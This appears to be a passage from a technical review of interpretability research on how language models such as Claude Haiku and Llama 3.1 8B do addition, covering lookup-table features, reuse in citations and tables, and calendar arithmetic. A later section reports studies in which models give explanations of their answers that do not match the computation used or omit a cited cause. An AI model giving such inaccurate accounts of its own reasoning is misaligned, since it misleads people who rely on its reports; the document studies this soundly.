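Digits can still have their own neurons in such a model. Baeumel and colleagues repeated their experiment on Gemma 2 9B and also found separate pathways for the digit positions. They argue that this separation is more surprising in the models with longer number tokens, because those tokens don't separate the digits.

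The difference matters most for a test by Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, of whether a language model could group features, which can take one to two hours per graph by hand. They used Gemma-2-2B with transcoders that each cover one layer. GPT-5 mini wrote a short description of each feature, based on five passages of text and the output tokens that the feature promotes, and then sorted the descriptions into named groups. On questions such as the capital of the state containing Dallas, the method found a group for the unstated middle step in 97 of 100 prompts.

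On about 200 addition problems, it found almost no arithmetic. A second round of automated judging sorted the names of the 1,885 groups:

| What the name refers to | Groups | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tokens on the page, such as a digit or a plus sign | 1,228 | 65% |
| Producing a number | 542 | 29% |
| A step in the arithmetic | 12 | 1% |
| Something else | 103 | 5% |

Gemma may still have a circuit like Haiku's. The two published graphs explain the leading digits of their sums, the 1 in 150 (60+90) and the 5 in 519 (114+405), and neither requires the last digit of the sum. GPT-5 mini also labelled the features without operand plots, and Ameisen and colleagues had mislabelled features too when they lacked those plots. The test is therefore better evidence about the labels than about the mechanism. Patel and colleagues themselves call the labels too coarse to reveal the known structure.

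Their most useful finding is that the standard quality scores did not reveal the problem. On 20 of the arithmetic graphs, a language model given a group's description picked out which of ten features belonged to the group 87% of the time, against 10% by chance. It matched groups with passages of text only 70% of the time, against 50% by chance. A group called "digit tokens" can score highly just because all its members respond to digits.

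In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of methods for recovering features, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out that a network doesn't necessarily use a feature just because people can describe it well in words. They also cite experiments in which sparse autoencoders scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on several common evaluations, even though the directions in the former had barely moved from their random starting points. High scores for readable labels therefore can't establish whether the model contains a lookup table.

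The test would be more informative if it used a model such as Llama 3.1 8B, which has to produce 95 in one step, and gave the annotator each feature's operand plot along with the text.

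## Citation years, a cost table and astronomical timings

An operand plot shows how a feature behaves on plain sums, which make up very little of the text Haiku processes. Ameisen and colleagues therefore searched four public collections of text for other places where a feature is active, and displayed the passages that activated it most strongly, along with some that activated it less. For _6 + _9, the lookup-table feature from the circuit for 36+59, these included journal citations, tables and lists of measurements that contained no plus signs.

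Lindsey and colleagues inspected the passages and published three of them. In each, they found a reason for the next number to end in 5 and traced it to a 6 and a 9. If they are right, Haiku uses the same entry of its addition table in very different kinds of text. Joshua Batson, a co-author, told a Stanford class in 2025 that this holds only if Haiku is adding a 6 to a 9 in every such passage. That is hard to check because none of the three passages states the sum, so someone has to work out which two numbers Haiku might be adding.

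### Volume 36 of *Polymer*

The citation comes from a passage that describes ways to make porous polymer structures and cites a paper for each. The last paper is by K. Whang, in *Polymer*, volume 36, page 837, from 1995. The feature is active where Haiku has to predict the year.

If a journal publishes one volume a year without gaps, then

$$\text{year} = (\text{founding year} - 1) + \text{volume}$$

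*Polymer* published its first volume in 1960, so a volume 0 would have appeared in 1959. Volume 36 therefore dates from 1959 + 36 = 1995.

Without the century, this is 59+36, the same sum as in the original prompt. That makes the two circuits easy to compare, but it makes the citation a weaker test of reuse. Volume 16 of a journal founded in 1980 would also date from 1995, but the sum would be 79+16, so it would test whether the feature works in citations when only the last digits are the same.

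### A cost table with a slip in it

The second text is a table for a business that gains 1,000 customers a month. These are its revenue and cost columns, in dollars, with the monthly rise in cost added on the right:

| Month | Revenue | Cost | Rise in cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 29,900 | 8,970 | |
| 2 | 29,900 | 8,970 | 0 |
| 3 | 59,800 | 17,940 | 8,970 |
| 4 | 89,700 | 26,880 | 8,940 |
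| 5 | 119,600 | 35,820 | 8,940 |

Lindsey and colleagues explain the last cost as 26,880 plus 8,970. But that makes 35,850, and the table has 35,820. The table itself had already gone wrong a month earlier. In the first three months the cost is 30% of the revenue, so month 4 should have been 26,910. (One column heading contains the placeholder NAME_1, which suggests a chatbot transcript with the names removed, so a language model may have made the slip.)

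Haiku could have predicted the cost in month 5 in at least three ways:

| Method | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Add 8,970, the rise in month 3 | 35,850 |
| Add 8,940, the latest rise | 35,820 |
| Take 30% of the revenue | 35,880 |

All three results begin with 35, which the feature could plausibly help to predict. Batson reads it as about 9,000 plus 26,000. The digits after the comma don't come from adding a 6 and a 9. If the rise were 8,970, they would be 850, but the 5 comes from adding 8 and 7, and the final digit is 0 under every method.

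The missing 30 dollars therefore doesn't affect the claim about the 35. It does matter for any claim that Haiku worked out the whole entry by adding 8,970, because the printed figure doesn't match that sum. The printed figure is part of the text Haiku was reading, not Haiku's own answer, and Lindsey and colleagues do not report which digits Haiku predicted after the comma.

The 30% rule is a bigger problem than the slip because it leads to 35 without adding a 6 and a 9. Even if Haiku does add the numbers, the source of the 9 isn't obvious. The number 8,970 begins with an 8, and 26 plus 8 is only 34. Rounding both numbers to the nearest thousand gives 27 plus 9, or 36, which is also wrong. To get 35, Haiku has to round 8,970 up but leave 26,880 at 26 thousand, or else carry 1 from the lower digits. Either way, it has to take the lower digits into account before a feature for 6 and 9 can help.

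### An end time at minute 45

The third text is a badly scanned astronomical record, with the letter o in place of many zeros. Each row begins with two values that are close together, which Lindsey and colleagues take to be the start and end of a measurement period. Earlier periods lasted 38 to 39 minutes, and the last one begins at minute 6, so they say Haiku predicts that it ends at minute 45.

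Here are four of the rows, with one scanning error corrected:

| Row | Start, in minutes | End, in minutes | Length |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 226 | 27.53 | 5.16, in the next hour | 37.63 |
| 228 | 6.53 | 44.43 | 37.90 |
| 234 | 36.51 | 15.25, in the next hour | 38.74 |
| 235 | 6.45 | 45.34 | 38.89 |

The published example is row 235. Row 228 also starts at minute 6, but it ends at minute 44, because the periods get slightly longer from row to row. Haiku would be off by one if it copied the ending of row 228, or if it dropped the decimals and added 6 and 38. It has to treat the length as about 39.

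The values are probably angles, not times. Batson could not make sense of the record, so he pasted it into Claude, which told him that the columns were start and end times. But from each row to the next, the first value grows by one whole unit and between 9 and 30 of the smallest units. If the units are degrees, minutes and seconds of arc, that is how far the Sun moves against the stars in a day in November. The record looks like a table of the Sun's position on successive days, with each position measured from two slightly different reference points. The arithmetic is the same either way, because angles and times both count in sixties, so the word "minute" can stay.

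As in the cost table, Haiku could reach the answer another way. The end values rise by about 28.6 minutes from row 233 to row 234, and the rise grows by about 1.4 minutes with each row. Haiku could therefore add about 30 to the previous end value of 15 and get 45 without using the start time.

Each of the three texts includes the number that supplies the 6: volume 36, a cost of 26,880 and minute 6. The number that supplies the 9 isn't given, so Haiku has to recall when *Polymer* began, estimate a rise in cost or work out the length of a period, and the lookup-table feature does none of this.

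### The graph for the citation

Lindsey and colleagues drew an attribution graph for the year in the *Polymer* citation. Using operand plots, they recognized five of its features as ones that are also active on plain sums. These combine with two groups of features, one for journals founded around 1960 and one for journals founded in years ending in 0.

The two groups provide the kinds of information that Haiku uses to add 36 and 59. If a journal began around 1960 and the volume number is in the thirties, the year is probably in the 1990s. If the journal began in a year ending in 0 and the volume number ends in 6, the year ends in 5.

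The lookup-table feature is supposed to combine the 6 with a 9, though, and the journal features represent a 0. Haiku may subtract 1 at some point, but it doesn't need to. During training, the features for founding years ending in 0 could have become directly connected to _6 + _9. Haiku would then get the right year without representing 1959, and "the year before the founding" would be a person's explanation of why that connection works.

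Lindsey and colleagues tested the graph by suppressing _6 + _9 in Haiku. The direct effect on the predicted year was weak. But the suppression also weakened the later sum and output features, and this indirect effect was strong enough to change the prediction, as expected of an intermediate step in a calculation.

They then replaced _6 + _9 with _9 + _9, and the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. The new last digit matches the inserted feature, since 9 + 9 = 18. The year 1998 is also what Haiku should predict for volume 39, since 1959 + 39 = 1998.

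A swap like this is more informative than suppression, because an arbitrary change is much more likely to break a calculation than to turn it into a different correct one. In the same paper, the researchers replaced the features for Texas with features for California as Haiku completed "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and Haiku answered "Sacramento" instead of "Austin".

There are still reasons for caution about the 1998 result. Lindsey and colleagues report only one swap of this kind, and if the intervention had made the last digit random, an 8 would have come up one time in ten. An 8 also appeared in the plain sum when Ameisen and colleagues reversed the features for the first number's 6 without inserting anything. A second swap would help settle whether the inserted feature is responsible. If it is, inserting a lookup-table feature for 7 and 9, for example, should make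 Haiku predict 1996.

Swaps can also require unnaturally strong activity. To make Haiku give a synonym of "small" instead of an antonym, Lindsey and colleagues had to insert the synonym features at about four times their normal activity. An insertion that strong shows what the later features can respond to, but not how much they depend on the original feature in an ordinary run.

### Addition, recall or a feature for a final 5

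Haiku might give the year as 1995 without calculating anything. The passage cites a published paper, and that citation may have appeared many times in Haiku's training data. Haiku may also have learned from other citations to volume 36 of *Polymer* that the volume is from 1995. Or it could copy the year from an earlier citation in the same passage, which is also from 1995.

The interventions are evidence that none of these is the whole explanation. If Haiku had only recalled or copied the year, it wouldn't have needed a feature for adding 6 and 9, so suppressing that feature should not have changed the prediction. 1998 also doesn't appear in the passage, so Haiku can't have copied it. The swap gave the year that fits the inserted digits, which is much easier to explain if Haiku builds the year from parts than if it retrieves the year whole.

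Haiku might still retrieve 1995 from memory while also calculating it. Suppression with negative values can push later features away from a 5 regardless of what supported it, so the intervention could be strong enough to override both. The graph for Haiku's two-step answer about Dallas shows a similar mixture, with a path through Texas and a shortcut that links Dallas and "capital" more directly to Austin. Even to do the addition, Haiku has to recall something about *Polymer*, because the passage doesn't mention when the journal began.

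The swap is much weaker evidence against another possibility, that in ordinary text _6 + _9 only signals that the next number will end in 5. Ameisen and colleagues at first labelled a feature of this type that way. If they had been right, and _9 + _9 only signalled a final 8, replacing _6 + _9 with _9 + _9 would still have changed 1995 to 1998.

The operand plot is better evidence here, because on plain sums the feature responds to a 6 and a 9, not to every sum ending in 5. The weak direct effect in the citation is further evidence, because a feature that only produced a final 5 would probably act on the output more directly. But the operand plot covers only plain sums, and a feature can respond to more things in ordinary text.

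If the researchers have identified the right numbers, the three passages are evidence for addition. If the feature responded to any upcoming 5, and the ten ordered pairs of last digits whose sum ends in 5 were equally common, the chance that all three passages would involve a 6 and a 9 would be (2/10)³, or one in 125.

That figure overstates the evidence, because the researchers already knew which digits they were looking for. The year 1995 is also 1960 plus 35, where the last digits added are 0 and 5. The cost can also be read as 26 plus 8 plus a carry, and the end time as 15 plus 30. With so many ways to choose the numbers, a 6 and a 9 are easier to find than the calculation assumes.

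### Checks that the same texts allow

Two of the published passages contain other numbers that could separate a feature for 6 and 9 from a feature for a final 5. This table shows where each kind should be active:

| Number to predict | Last digits to add | Feature for 6 and 9 | Feature for a final 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1995, for volume 36 of *Polymer* | 6 and 9 | Active | Active |
| 1995, for volume 1 of *Tissue Engineering* | 1 and 4 | Inactive | Active |
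| Minute 15, in row 234 | 6 and 9 | Active | Active |
| Minute 5, in row 226 | 7 and 8 | Inactive | Active |
| Minute 44, in row 228 | 6 and 8 | Inactive | Inactive |

The published displays shade each token according to how active the feature is, so a reader can compare these places. Lindsey and colleagues discuss only the token in the astronomical record where the feature is most active. Rows 226 and 234 are the most useful pair to compare, because both end times end in 5 and both periods run into the next hour. The *Tissue Engineering* citation is less useful, because Haiku can get the year of a journal's first volume by recalling when the journal began, and so may not be doing addition there.

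A controlled version would be easy to write. Volume 36 of a journal founded in 1960, volume 35 of one founded in 1961 and volume 34 of one founded in 1962 all date from 1995, but only the first requires adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. One could put real journals with these founding years into the same sentence and compare the feature's activity. This would also show whether the founding year matters or the feature responds to any volume number ending in 6.

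Lindsey and colleagues report an intervention only for the citation. For the cost table and the astronomical record, the evidence is that the _6 + _9 feature is active where adding a 6 and a 9 would be useful. Interventions are still needed on both. If Haiku gets the 35 in the cost table by adding 26 and 9, replacing _6 + _9 with _9 + _9 should change it to 38, and the same swap should change minute 45 in the astronomical record to minute 48.

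Activity alone can be misleading, as the paper's study of translation shows. Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku the same request for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Of the 27 features in the groups they called multilingual, 20 were active in all three languages. Only 10 of the 27 had enough influence to remain in all three graphs after pruning.

### How often Haiku reuses the feature

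Three examples can show that reuse happens, but not how common it is. The displays start with the passages where a feature is most active and then sample weaker activity, so they are not a random selection of the places where it is active. Lindsey and colleagues say citations like the one from *Polymer* are relatively common among the feature's examples, but give no count.

It would be useful to know how often Haiku is really adding a 6 and a 9 when the feature is active. In his talk, Batson showed more of the feature's examples, including the proceedings of a conference, a bare list of numbers and some coordinates. In the proceedings, Haiku had to predict the volume number, 35. Batson said that, if the interpretation is correct, the 35 has to come from a 9 and a 6, but he did not say what those numbers were. Until someone finds them, the example can't count in favour of the interpretation.

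The other rate is how often the feature is active when a text does call for adding a 6 and a 9. It may be fairly low, because transcoders tend to split one general role among several narrower features. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Features also seemed to become less general as the transcoder grew. Other citations that require adding a 6 and a 9 may therefore activate a different lookup-table feature, even if Haiku itself handles them all in the same way.

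*Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) reports that Llama 3.1 8B also uses one addition mechanism for months, weekdays, hours and plain sums. The model's weights are public, so outside researchers can count cases of shared addition in it.

### How Haiku finds the numbers to add

The prompt "calc: 36+59=" contains both numbers and the plus sign. In the citation, Haiku has to pick out 36 as the volume, ignore the page number 837, and connect the title *Polymer* with a founding date. In the cost table, it has to use the previous row of the right column. In the astronomical record, it has to combine a start time from one row with a length that it can only get by comparing the values in earlier rows.

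Lindsey and colleagues say that Haiku must work out that addition is appropriate, and what to add, before the addition features can operate. They leave how it does this to future work. For one text, the citation graph shows part of how, with features for the journal's founding year feeding into the calculation. It can't show why Haiku uses the 36 and not the 837, because that choice probably depends on attention, which the graphs don't explain.

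The interventions have the same limit. Replacing the _6 + _9 lookup-table feature changes what Haiku does with the numbers after it has found them. To study how it finds them, researchers could swap the volume and page numbers in the citation, or replace *Polymer* with a journal founded in another year, and see which features change before the lookup-table feature does.

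## A bracketed expression and a conversation: addition inside longer prompts

In "calc: 36+59=", the sum is also what Haiku has to output next, as is the year in the journal citation. In a longer calculation, a sum may be only an intermediate step. A feature that pushes Haiku to output the sum would then push it towards a mistake. Lindsey and colleagues examined this problem with a line of code, `assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==`, which Haiku correctly completes with 27.

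### A 9 that Haiku should not output

The attribution graph contains a lookup-table feature for each step, one for 4+5 and one for 3×9. This suggests that Haiku computes 9 first and then multiplies it by 3 to get 27, rather than adding 3×4 and 3×5.

The 4+5 feature raises the score of the output "9", just as it should in a plain sum. The graph also has a group of "expression type" features, which are active on expressions that add two numbers and then multiply the result. These are the main connections that Lindsey and colleagues describe:

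| Features | What they promote or suppress |
| --- | --- |
| Expression type: add, then multiply | Promote 4+5, 3×9 and "9 as an intermediate step" |
| 4+5 | Promotes the output 9 and features that use 9 as an input |
| "9 as an intermediate step" | Weakly suppresses the output 9 |
| 3×9 | Promotes the output 27 |
| Multiply by 3, multiple of 9 | Contribute to the multiplication |

The 4+5 feature can play both roles while writing the same output to the residual stream, because its effect depends on which later features are active. In a plain sum, no multiplication features use the 9, so the push towards outputting it is useful. In the bracketed expression, the 3×9 feature can use the 9 as an input. A single entry for 4+5 can therefore serve the plain sum, (4+5)×3 and (4+5)×7.

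It is less clear what keeps Haiku from outputting 9. The intermediate-step feature has its strongest negative effects on that output, but its influence in this graph is weak. The strongest suppression of 9 comes from error nodes, so its source is unknown. Lindsey and colleagues say they can't tell whether the intermediate-step feature matters for suppressing 9 in Haiku itself.

Haiku may only have to give 27 a higher score than 9, without suppressing 9. The 3×9 feature could do this while 9 still gets some support. The features for multiples of 9 would probably not be enough, since 9 is also a multiple of 9.

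Lindsey and colleagues report no intervention on this prompt. A good test would be a swap like the one they made in the citation. Replacing the 4+5 feature with one for 4+4 should change the answer from 27 to 24. If the answer stayed at 27, Haiku could probably produce it another way, such as by having memorized a common expression. Reversing the expression-type features should also make 9 a stronger candidate. Without such tests, the graph is a plausible hypothesis about one short expression, and the general strategy that Lindsey and colleagues infer from it is even more speculative.

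### Intermediate results in other models

*Interpreting the Latent Structure of Operator Precedence in Language Models* (2025) looked for intermediate results in Llama 3.2-3B by converting the activity at each layer into token scores, a step the model normally performs only after its last layer. In 2,799 of 4,401 prompts (63.6%), the intermediate result had the highest score at some layer. It always reached the top after an MLP block, never after an attention block. So a partial result can be the highest-scoring token partway through the model, which is the risk that Lindsey and colleagues describe. In the other prompts, Llama may have skipped the intermediate step or represented it in a form that this method can't detect.

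*All for One* (2025) also gives evidence that models reuse the same parts for longer calculations. It reports a single subgraph that handles arithmetic with two or three numbers, whether the problem is written in symbols or words.

Later work at Anthropic used a different tool, the Jacobian lens, on newer Claude models. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* defines it through a matrix for each layer:

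$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

Here $h_{\ell,t}$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and token position $t$, and $h_{\text{final},t'}$ is the residual stream after the last layer at position $t'$, which is $t$ or later. The derivative measures how much a small change in $h_{\ell,t}$ would alter $h_{\text{final},t'}$. The average runs over positions and a thousand prompts. Multiplying a layer's activity by this matrix and converting the result into token scores gives a list of words that the activity tends to make the model output, now or later. Because of the averaging, a word can appear on the list even if the model won't output it in the current text.

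In one experiment in Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), researchers told Claude to work out 3² − 2 in its head while it copied a sentence about a painting. The lens showed "nine" and then, at later layers, "seven", although Claude's output was only the copied sentence. To test whether Claude uses such intermediate concepts, the researchers asked it how many legs the animal that spins webs has. When they replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. This intervention was on a question about animals, and the same kind of test is missing for (4+5)×3.

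These results may also explain why the 4+5 feature promotes the output 9 even when 9 is only an intermediate step. If a model stores an intermediate result as a pattern that usually leads it to output that number, then storing the result also pushes the model somewhat towards outputting it.

Anthropic also reports that Claude can describe the contents of these patterns when asked, but is less able to describe its other activity. The number 9 is easier to express in one word than the estimate "near 92" or the property "ends in 5". The lens finds only concepts that match a single token, so it is poorly suited to checking whether Haiku could report the main parts of its addition circuit.

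### How Haiku explained 95

Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku for 36+59 in one word, and it answered 95. When they asked it to explain briefly how it got that, Haiku said it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens, 3+5+1, to get 9.

The researchers also drew an attribution graph for the 95 in this conversation. It contained the same set of input, add, lookup-table and sum features as the graph for "calc: 36+59=". The check was necessary because Haiku might have added differently when asked in a chat. The explanation can't have influenced the answer, since Haiku gave the answer first.

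Haiku's explanation is partly right:

| Haiku's explanation | What the graph for the answer shows |
| --- | --- |
| 6+9=15 | A lookup-table feature for 6 and 9 that leads to "ends in 5" |
| Carry the 1 | No corresponding box |
| 3+5+1=9 | No corresponding box |
| No mention of an estimate | Features that estimate the size of the sum |

Haiku could still have a carry signal that the graph leaves out, and other models contain information about carries. In *Addition in Four Movements* (2025), probes (simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activity) detected carries in three-digit sums with nearly 100% accuracy by layer 19. But other probes identified the sum just as well by the same layer, so the results don't show that the model computes the carry before the digit that depends on it, as the written method requires.

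Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, tried to change the carry inside Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, an open model. He took pairs of sums that differed in whether a particular column received a carry, and transferred internal activity from one sum to the other. If the activity controlled the carry, only the digit in that column should have changed. A method that learns which part of the activity to swap gave exactly the predicted answer in 12.5% of 64 pairs. Replacing the activity at a chosen layer never did. Dalton's probes could read the carries, but the swaps rarely produced the predicted answer, so finding a carry signal in Haiku would not be enough to show that Haiku had added the way it described.

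### Where the explanation may have come from

Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to two separate learning processes. Haiku learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training data, and people usually describe carrying when they explain addition. It learned to add directly because training rewarded correct predictions, whatever procedure produced them. Anthropic's plain-language summary says more cautiously that the mismatch "may reflect" this difference.

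The caution is appropriate because the researchers traced the answer, not the explanation. Imitation is still a natural guess, since the reply closely matches a textbook explanation. The question may also have encouraged that kind of reply, because someone who asks how to get 95 often wants a method to follow. However, Haiku did phrase its reply as an account of what it had done.

The obvious next step is to draw a graph for a word in the explanation, such as "carried", and see whether it leads back to the features that produced 95. Such a link is possible in principle because attention heads can still draw on activity from earlier positions in the conversation. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) made a similar comparison in models fine-tuned to make certain choices. The components behind the choice and those behind the description overlapped more in the models that described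 their preferences accurately.

For addition, such an overlap would be hard to interpret. Haiku has to add 6 and 9 again to write "6+9=15" in its explanation, so it could activate the same lookup-table feature without using the earlier calculation. A fair comparison would need a control, such as asking Haiku to explain how another person got 95.

### One mismatch and the broader claim

Lindsey and colleagues call the conversation a simple case of a model lacking "metacognitive" insight into something it can do. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) lists criteria that help separate this claim from the mismatch itself. To count as introspective, a report must be accurate and must depend on the internal state it describes, so that changing the state would change the report.

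Haiku's explanation is at least partly inaccurate. The conversation doesn't test whether the explanation depends on how the model computed the answer. If a model really did carry the 1, the same reply would be accurate, but it could still be a memorized explanation that happened to fit.

Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, shows how hard it is to establish or rule out this dependence. He gave models multiple-choice questions with a sentence saying that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. Three models then chose that option 64 to 68 percentage points more often. When asked to explain their answers, three of the four models he tested mentioned the expert in at most 1.8% of cases, and the fourth in 6.4%.

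The models' explanations clearly left out a cause of their answers, but a model could use information about the expert while writing its explanation and never mention it. Eftekharizadeh therefore looked for internal evidence of such use. In his three main models, every promising result failed a control designed to rule out other interpretations. The strongest result was a direction in the model's activity that seemed to carry the expert's choice, but a direction fitted to scrambled labels reproduced 61% to 76% of its effect. He concludes only that use of the information was "not established". The same conclusion fits Haiku's failure to mention a size estimate.

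Broader tests of self-reports give mixed results. In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, Ferrara (2026) altered the internal activity of eight open models and asked them whether anything had changed. Their answers were no better than chance. Yet in two of the models, probes detected the change from the same activity with 75% to 95.8% accuracy, so the activity contained information that the models didn't report. A model fine-tuned for the task reported the change almost perfectly. The eight models had at most 15 billion parameters, and Ferrara leaves the question open for larger ones.

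*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) inserted concepts into models' activity and found that the models had at least a limited ability to report on them, but warned that apparent introspection is often made up. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) reviews an experiment on models fine-tuned to give certain weights to the attributes of their options. The weights the models reported correlated at about 0.5 with the weights that drove their choices, and training on accurate reports raised the correlation to about 0.75. However, those weights are stable preferences, whereas Haiku was asked about a single calculation.

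So the general claim that models have no insight into their own computation is too strong, and one conversation about 36+59 could not have established it. None of these experiments tested whether a model's account of how it added matched the circuit it used.

### When a written carry affects the answer

The closest tests on arithmetic concern the steps a model writes before it answers. In one example from Anthropic, a problem required the square root of 0.64, and Claude's written steps matched its internal activity, which included features for the square root of 64. In another, Claude claimed to have calculated the cosine of a large number, but the researchers found no trace of a calculation.

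Dalton tested written carries more systematically, using versions of Olmo-3-7B-Instruct from three stages of its training. He blocked the model's attention to one part of its written working at a time and measured how much this changed its predictions for later steps or the final answer. Statements that applied a carry mattered more in the two later versions than in the earliest one. Repetitions of the problem mattered little in all three.

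The final version had also been trained with rewards for correct answers, and it was 6.2 percentage points more accurate when it wrote out its working. The two earlier versions showed no statistically significant gain from writing out their own working, but they were more accurate when they used the final version's instead.

A written "carry the 1" can therefore be a real step in a model's calculation if it comes before the answer. In Haiku's conversation it came afterwards, because the researchers had asked for the answer in one word. If they had asked for the working first, Haiku could have written the 5 and the carried 1, then used both to produce the 9. The same description might then have been accurate.

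## Months, weekdays and hours: shared addition in Llama 3.1 8B

Lindsey and colleagues tested Haiku's addition features on one text outside plain arithmetic, the journal citation. In May 2026, Sheridan Feucht, Tal Haklay and colleagues published *Arithmetic in the Wild*, a much larger test of whether an open model, Llama 3.1 8B, reuses addition across tasks. They studied how Llama answers 1,538 questions such as "What month is six months after August?" They conclude that it adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February, and that the addition happens in the same place as in a plain sum.

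### Two routes from August to February

Earlier research had shown that language models store months and weekdays on circles, in calendar order. Llama could therefore add months with a version of the Clock algorithm that has a period of 12. Each month would be 30°, so to find the month six months after August, Llama would add 180° to August's 240°. The total, 420°, is one full turn plus 60°, which is February's position.

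The other method uses ordinary numbers. August is the eighth month, 8+6 is 14, and the fourteenth month, counting past December, is February.

Both routes end at February, but the model's intermediate results differ. On a circle of months, 9 and 21 are the same point because both mean September, while the number route keeps them distinct until the model converts the number to a month.

Llama's mistakes are a first hint of which method it uses. In each question, the offset (the number of months, days or hours to add) could be up to twice the length of the cycle.

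| Task | Questions | Correct, offsets up to one cycle | Correct, all offsets | Correct, answer within the first cycle | Correct, answer past its end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Months | 288 | 82% | 65% | 100% | 55% |
| Weekdays | 98 | 92% | 71% | 95% | 65% |
| Hours | 1,152 | 97% | 71% | 100% | 61% |

The last two columns separate questions such as "three months after June" from those such as "three months after November", where the count runs past December. A rotation should handle both equally well, since a circle has no end. Llama answers every month question correctly when the count stays within the year, but barely half when it runs past December. This fits a model that adds correctly and then makes mistakes in the conversion, though questions that run past the end also tend to have larger offsets.

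### Finding a variable and copying it

To look inside, Feucht and colleagues used distributed alignment search, a method that finds which part of a model's activity carries a particular variable. Llama's residual stream has 4,096 numbers at each position. The search looks for a few directions in that space that carry, say, the starting month, and then copies only that part from one prompt to another:

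$$h = h_o + R\,(R^{\mathsf T} h_c - R^{\mathsf T} h_o)$$

Here $h_o$ is the activity on the original prompt, $h_c$ is the activity on the other prompt, and the columns of $R$ are the directions. Eight directions were enough for months and weekdays, but hours and plain sums needed up to 16. Llama stays fixed during training, and only $R$ is adjusted until copying has the expected effect on the answer. For example, copying the starting month from "six months after October" into "two months after April" should produce December, two months after October.

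The researchers ran the search at the last token of the prompt, in every layer. Just before the MLP in layer 18, copying either the starting month, weekday or hour or the offset gave the expected answer in at least 93% of held-out pairs. Just after that MLP, the success rate for the starting month fell by about 80 percentage points. Copying the answer now worked instead, in 85% of pairs for months, 98% for weekdays and 94% for hours. So the layer 18 MLP seems to combine the two inputs.

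The search found the same turning point for plain sums. But copying a single operand before layer 18 worked less often, in only 62% to 64% of pairs, perhaps because Llama has already begun to combine the two numbers by then.

Training directions until copying works can make a variable look more cleanly represented than it is. However, the researchers trained each set of directions on only one task, so copying from one task to another tests the directions on something they weren't trained to do.

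### From sums to months and back

If Llama adds the same way in both tasks, copying its activity on "6+8=" into a question about months should produce the answer February. Feucht and colleagues copied the part of the activity that lies along the answer directions of both tasks combined. At layer 18, copying this activity from a plain sum into a calendar question produced the predicted month, weekday or hour at least 40% of the time. Random guessing would be right 8% of the time for months, 14% for weekdays and 4% for hours.

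The success rate was 40%, but some of the failures occurred because Llama often gets the conversion wrong even without interference. For months, the copied sums did about as well as ordinary questions with sums of the same size. In the month and weekday questions, Llama's later layers treated a copied number such as 14 as a sum to convert, rather than simply outputting it.

Copying activity in the other direction, from a calendar question into an unrelated plain sum, revealed the number Llama had computed for the question. For "six months after August", the expected output was 14. Across the month questions, Llama gave the expected number in over 60% of cases, counting answers exactly 100 too high, such as 114. The copying never made a month more likely as the output. Questions with the same answer but different sums, such as 9 and 21 for September, produced different numbers. This is the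 strongest evidence against a rotation around the months, because 9 and 21 are at the same point on a circle with a period of 12.

Llama plausibly gives the answers that are 100 too high because calendar sums are too small to need a hundreds digit, and the periods in its number code (2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100) all divide 100. The numbers 14 and 114 therefore have the same position on every circle. Haiku's `sum = _95` feature also doesn't distinguish 95 from 195.

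The method even worked on questions that Llama got wrong. For example, Llama gave the wrong answer when asked which month is twenty months after October, which is the thirtieth month, or June. Copying activity from wrongly answered month questions into plain sums gave the correct sum in 63% of interventions. In those cases, Llama had done the addition but failed to turn the result into a month.

For weekdays, the output numbers were consistently 4 higher than they should have been with Monday as day 1, as if Monday were 5. The researchers found this shift by copying from weekdays to sums, and it predicted the results of copying in the other direction reasonably well. The results of a later experiment were most consistent with Saturday as 0. The two numberings may be compatible, since counting up from Monday as 5 makes Saturday 10, and 10 and 0 fall at the same point on circles with periods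 of 2, 5 and 10. The researchers call this part messy and do not claim to understand how Llama numbers the days.

### Steering the number circles

The copying experiments show that a number is present at layer 18 but not how Llama represents it. To find out, the researchers trained probes on plain sums to detect Fourier features, the wave-like directions that earlier studies had found in other models. Using the same probes, they then found circles with periods of 2, 5 and 10 in the activity for months, weekdays and hours.

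They also looked for the calendar's own circles and found them at the token for the starting month or day. At the last token, the circles did not appear reliably until layers 22 to 25, well after the answer had formed. The search covered only the five directions in which the activity varied most, so it could have missed a fainter circle.

The researchers then used the number circles to change Llama's answers. For "four months after March", the sum is 4 + 3 = 7, so the answer is July. Moving the activity to the position of 6 on every circle should change the answer to June. On average across the questions, this kind of steering made the intended month, weekday or hour much more likely.

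But to steer the model, the researchers had to enlarge the circles to ten times their natural size, and results varied by question. Steering worked for most targets on "seven months after January" and largely failed on "three months after January". They take this as a sign that the circles at layer 18 don't fully control what happens later. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a plain-language account by members of the same team, calls the story "compelling, but incomplete" for this reason. Copying real activity between prompts needs no such enlargement, so the case for shared addition doesn't depend on the steering.

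### The 28 neurons

The layer 18 MLP has thousands of neurons, and most of them have little to do with addition. To find the ones that do, Feucht and colleagues measured how much of each neuron's output direction $d$ lies within the answer directions $R$ for plain sums:

$$\omega = \frac{\lVert R^{\mathsf T} d \rVert}{\lVert d \rVert}$$

The score ranges from 0, for a neuron that doesn't write to those directions at all, to 1, for a neuron that writes only to them. The researchers chose a cutoff of 0.4 by eye, and 28 neurons qualified, about 0.2% of the layer. They repeated the search with the directions for months, weekdays and hours, and found 16, 15 and 26 neurons. All of these were among the 28 except one of the hours neurons.

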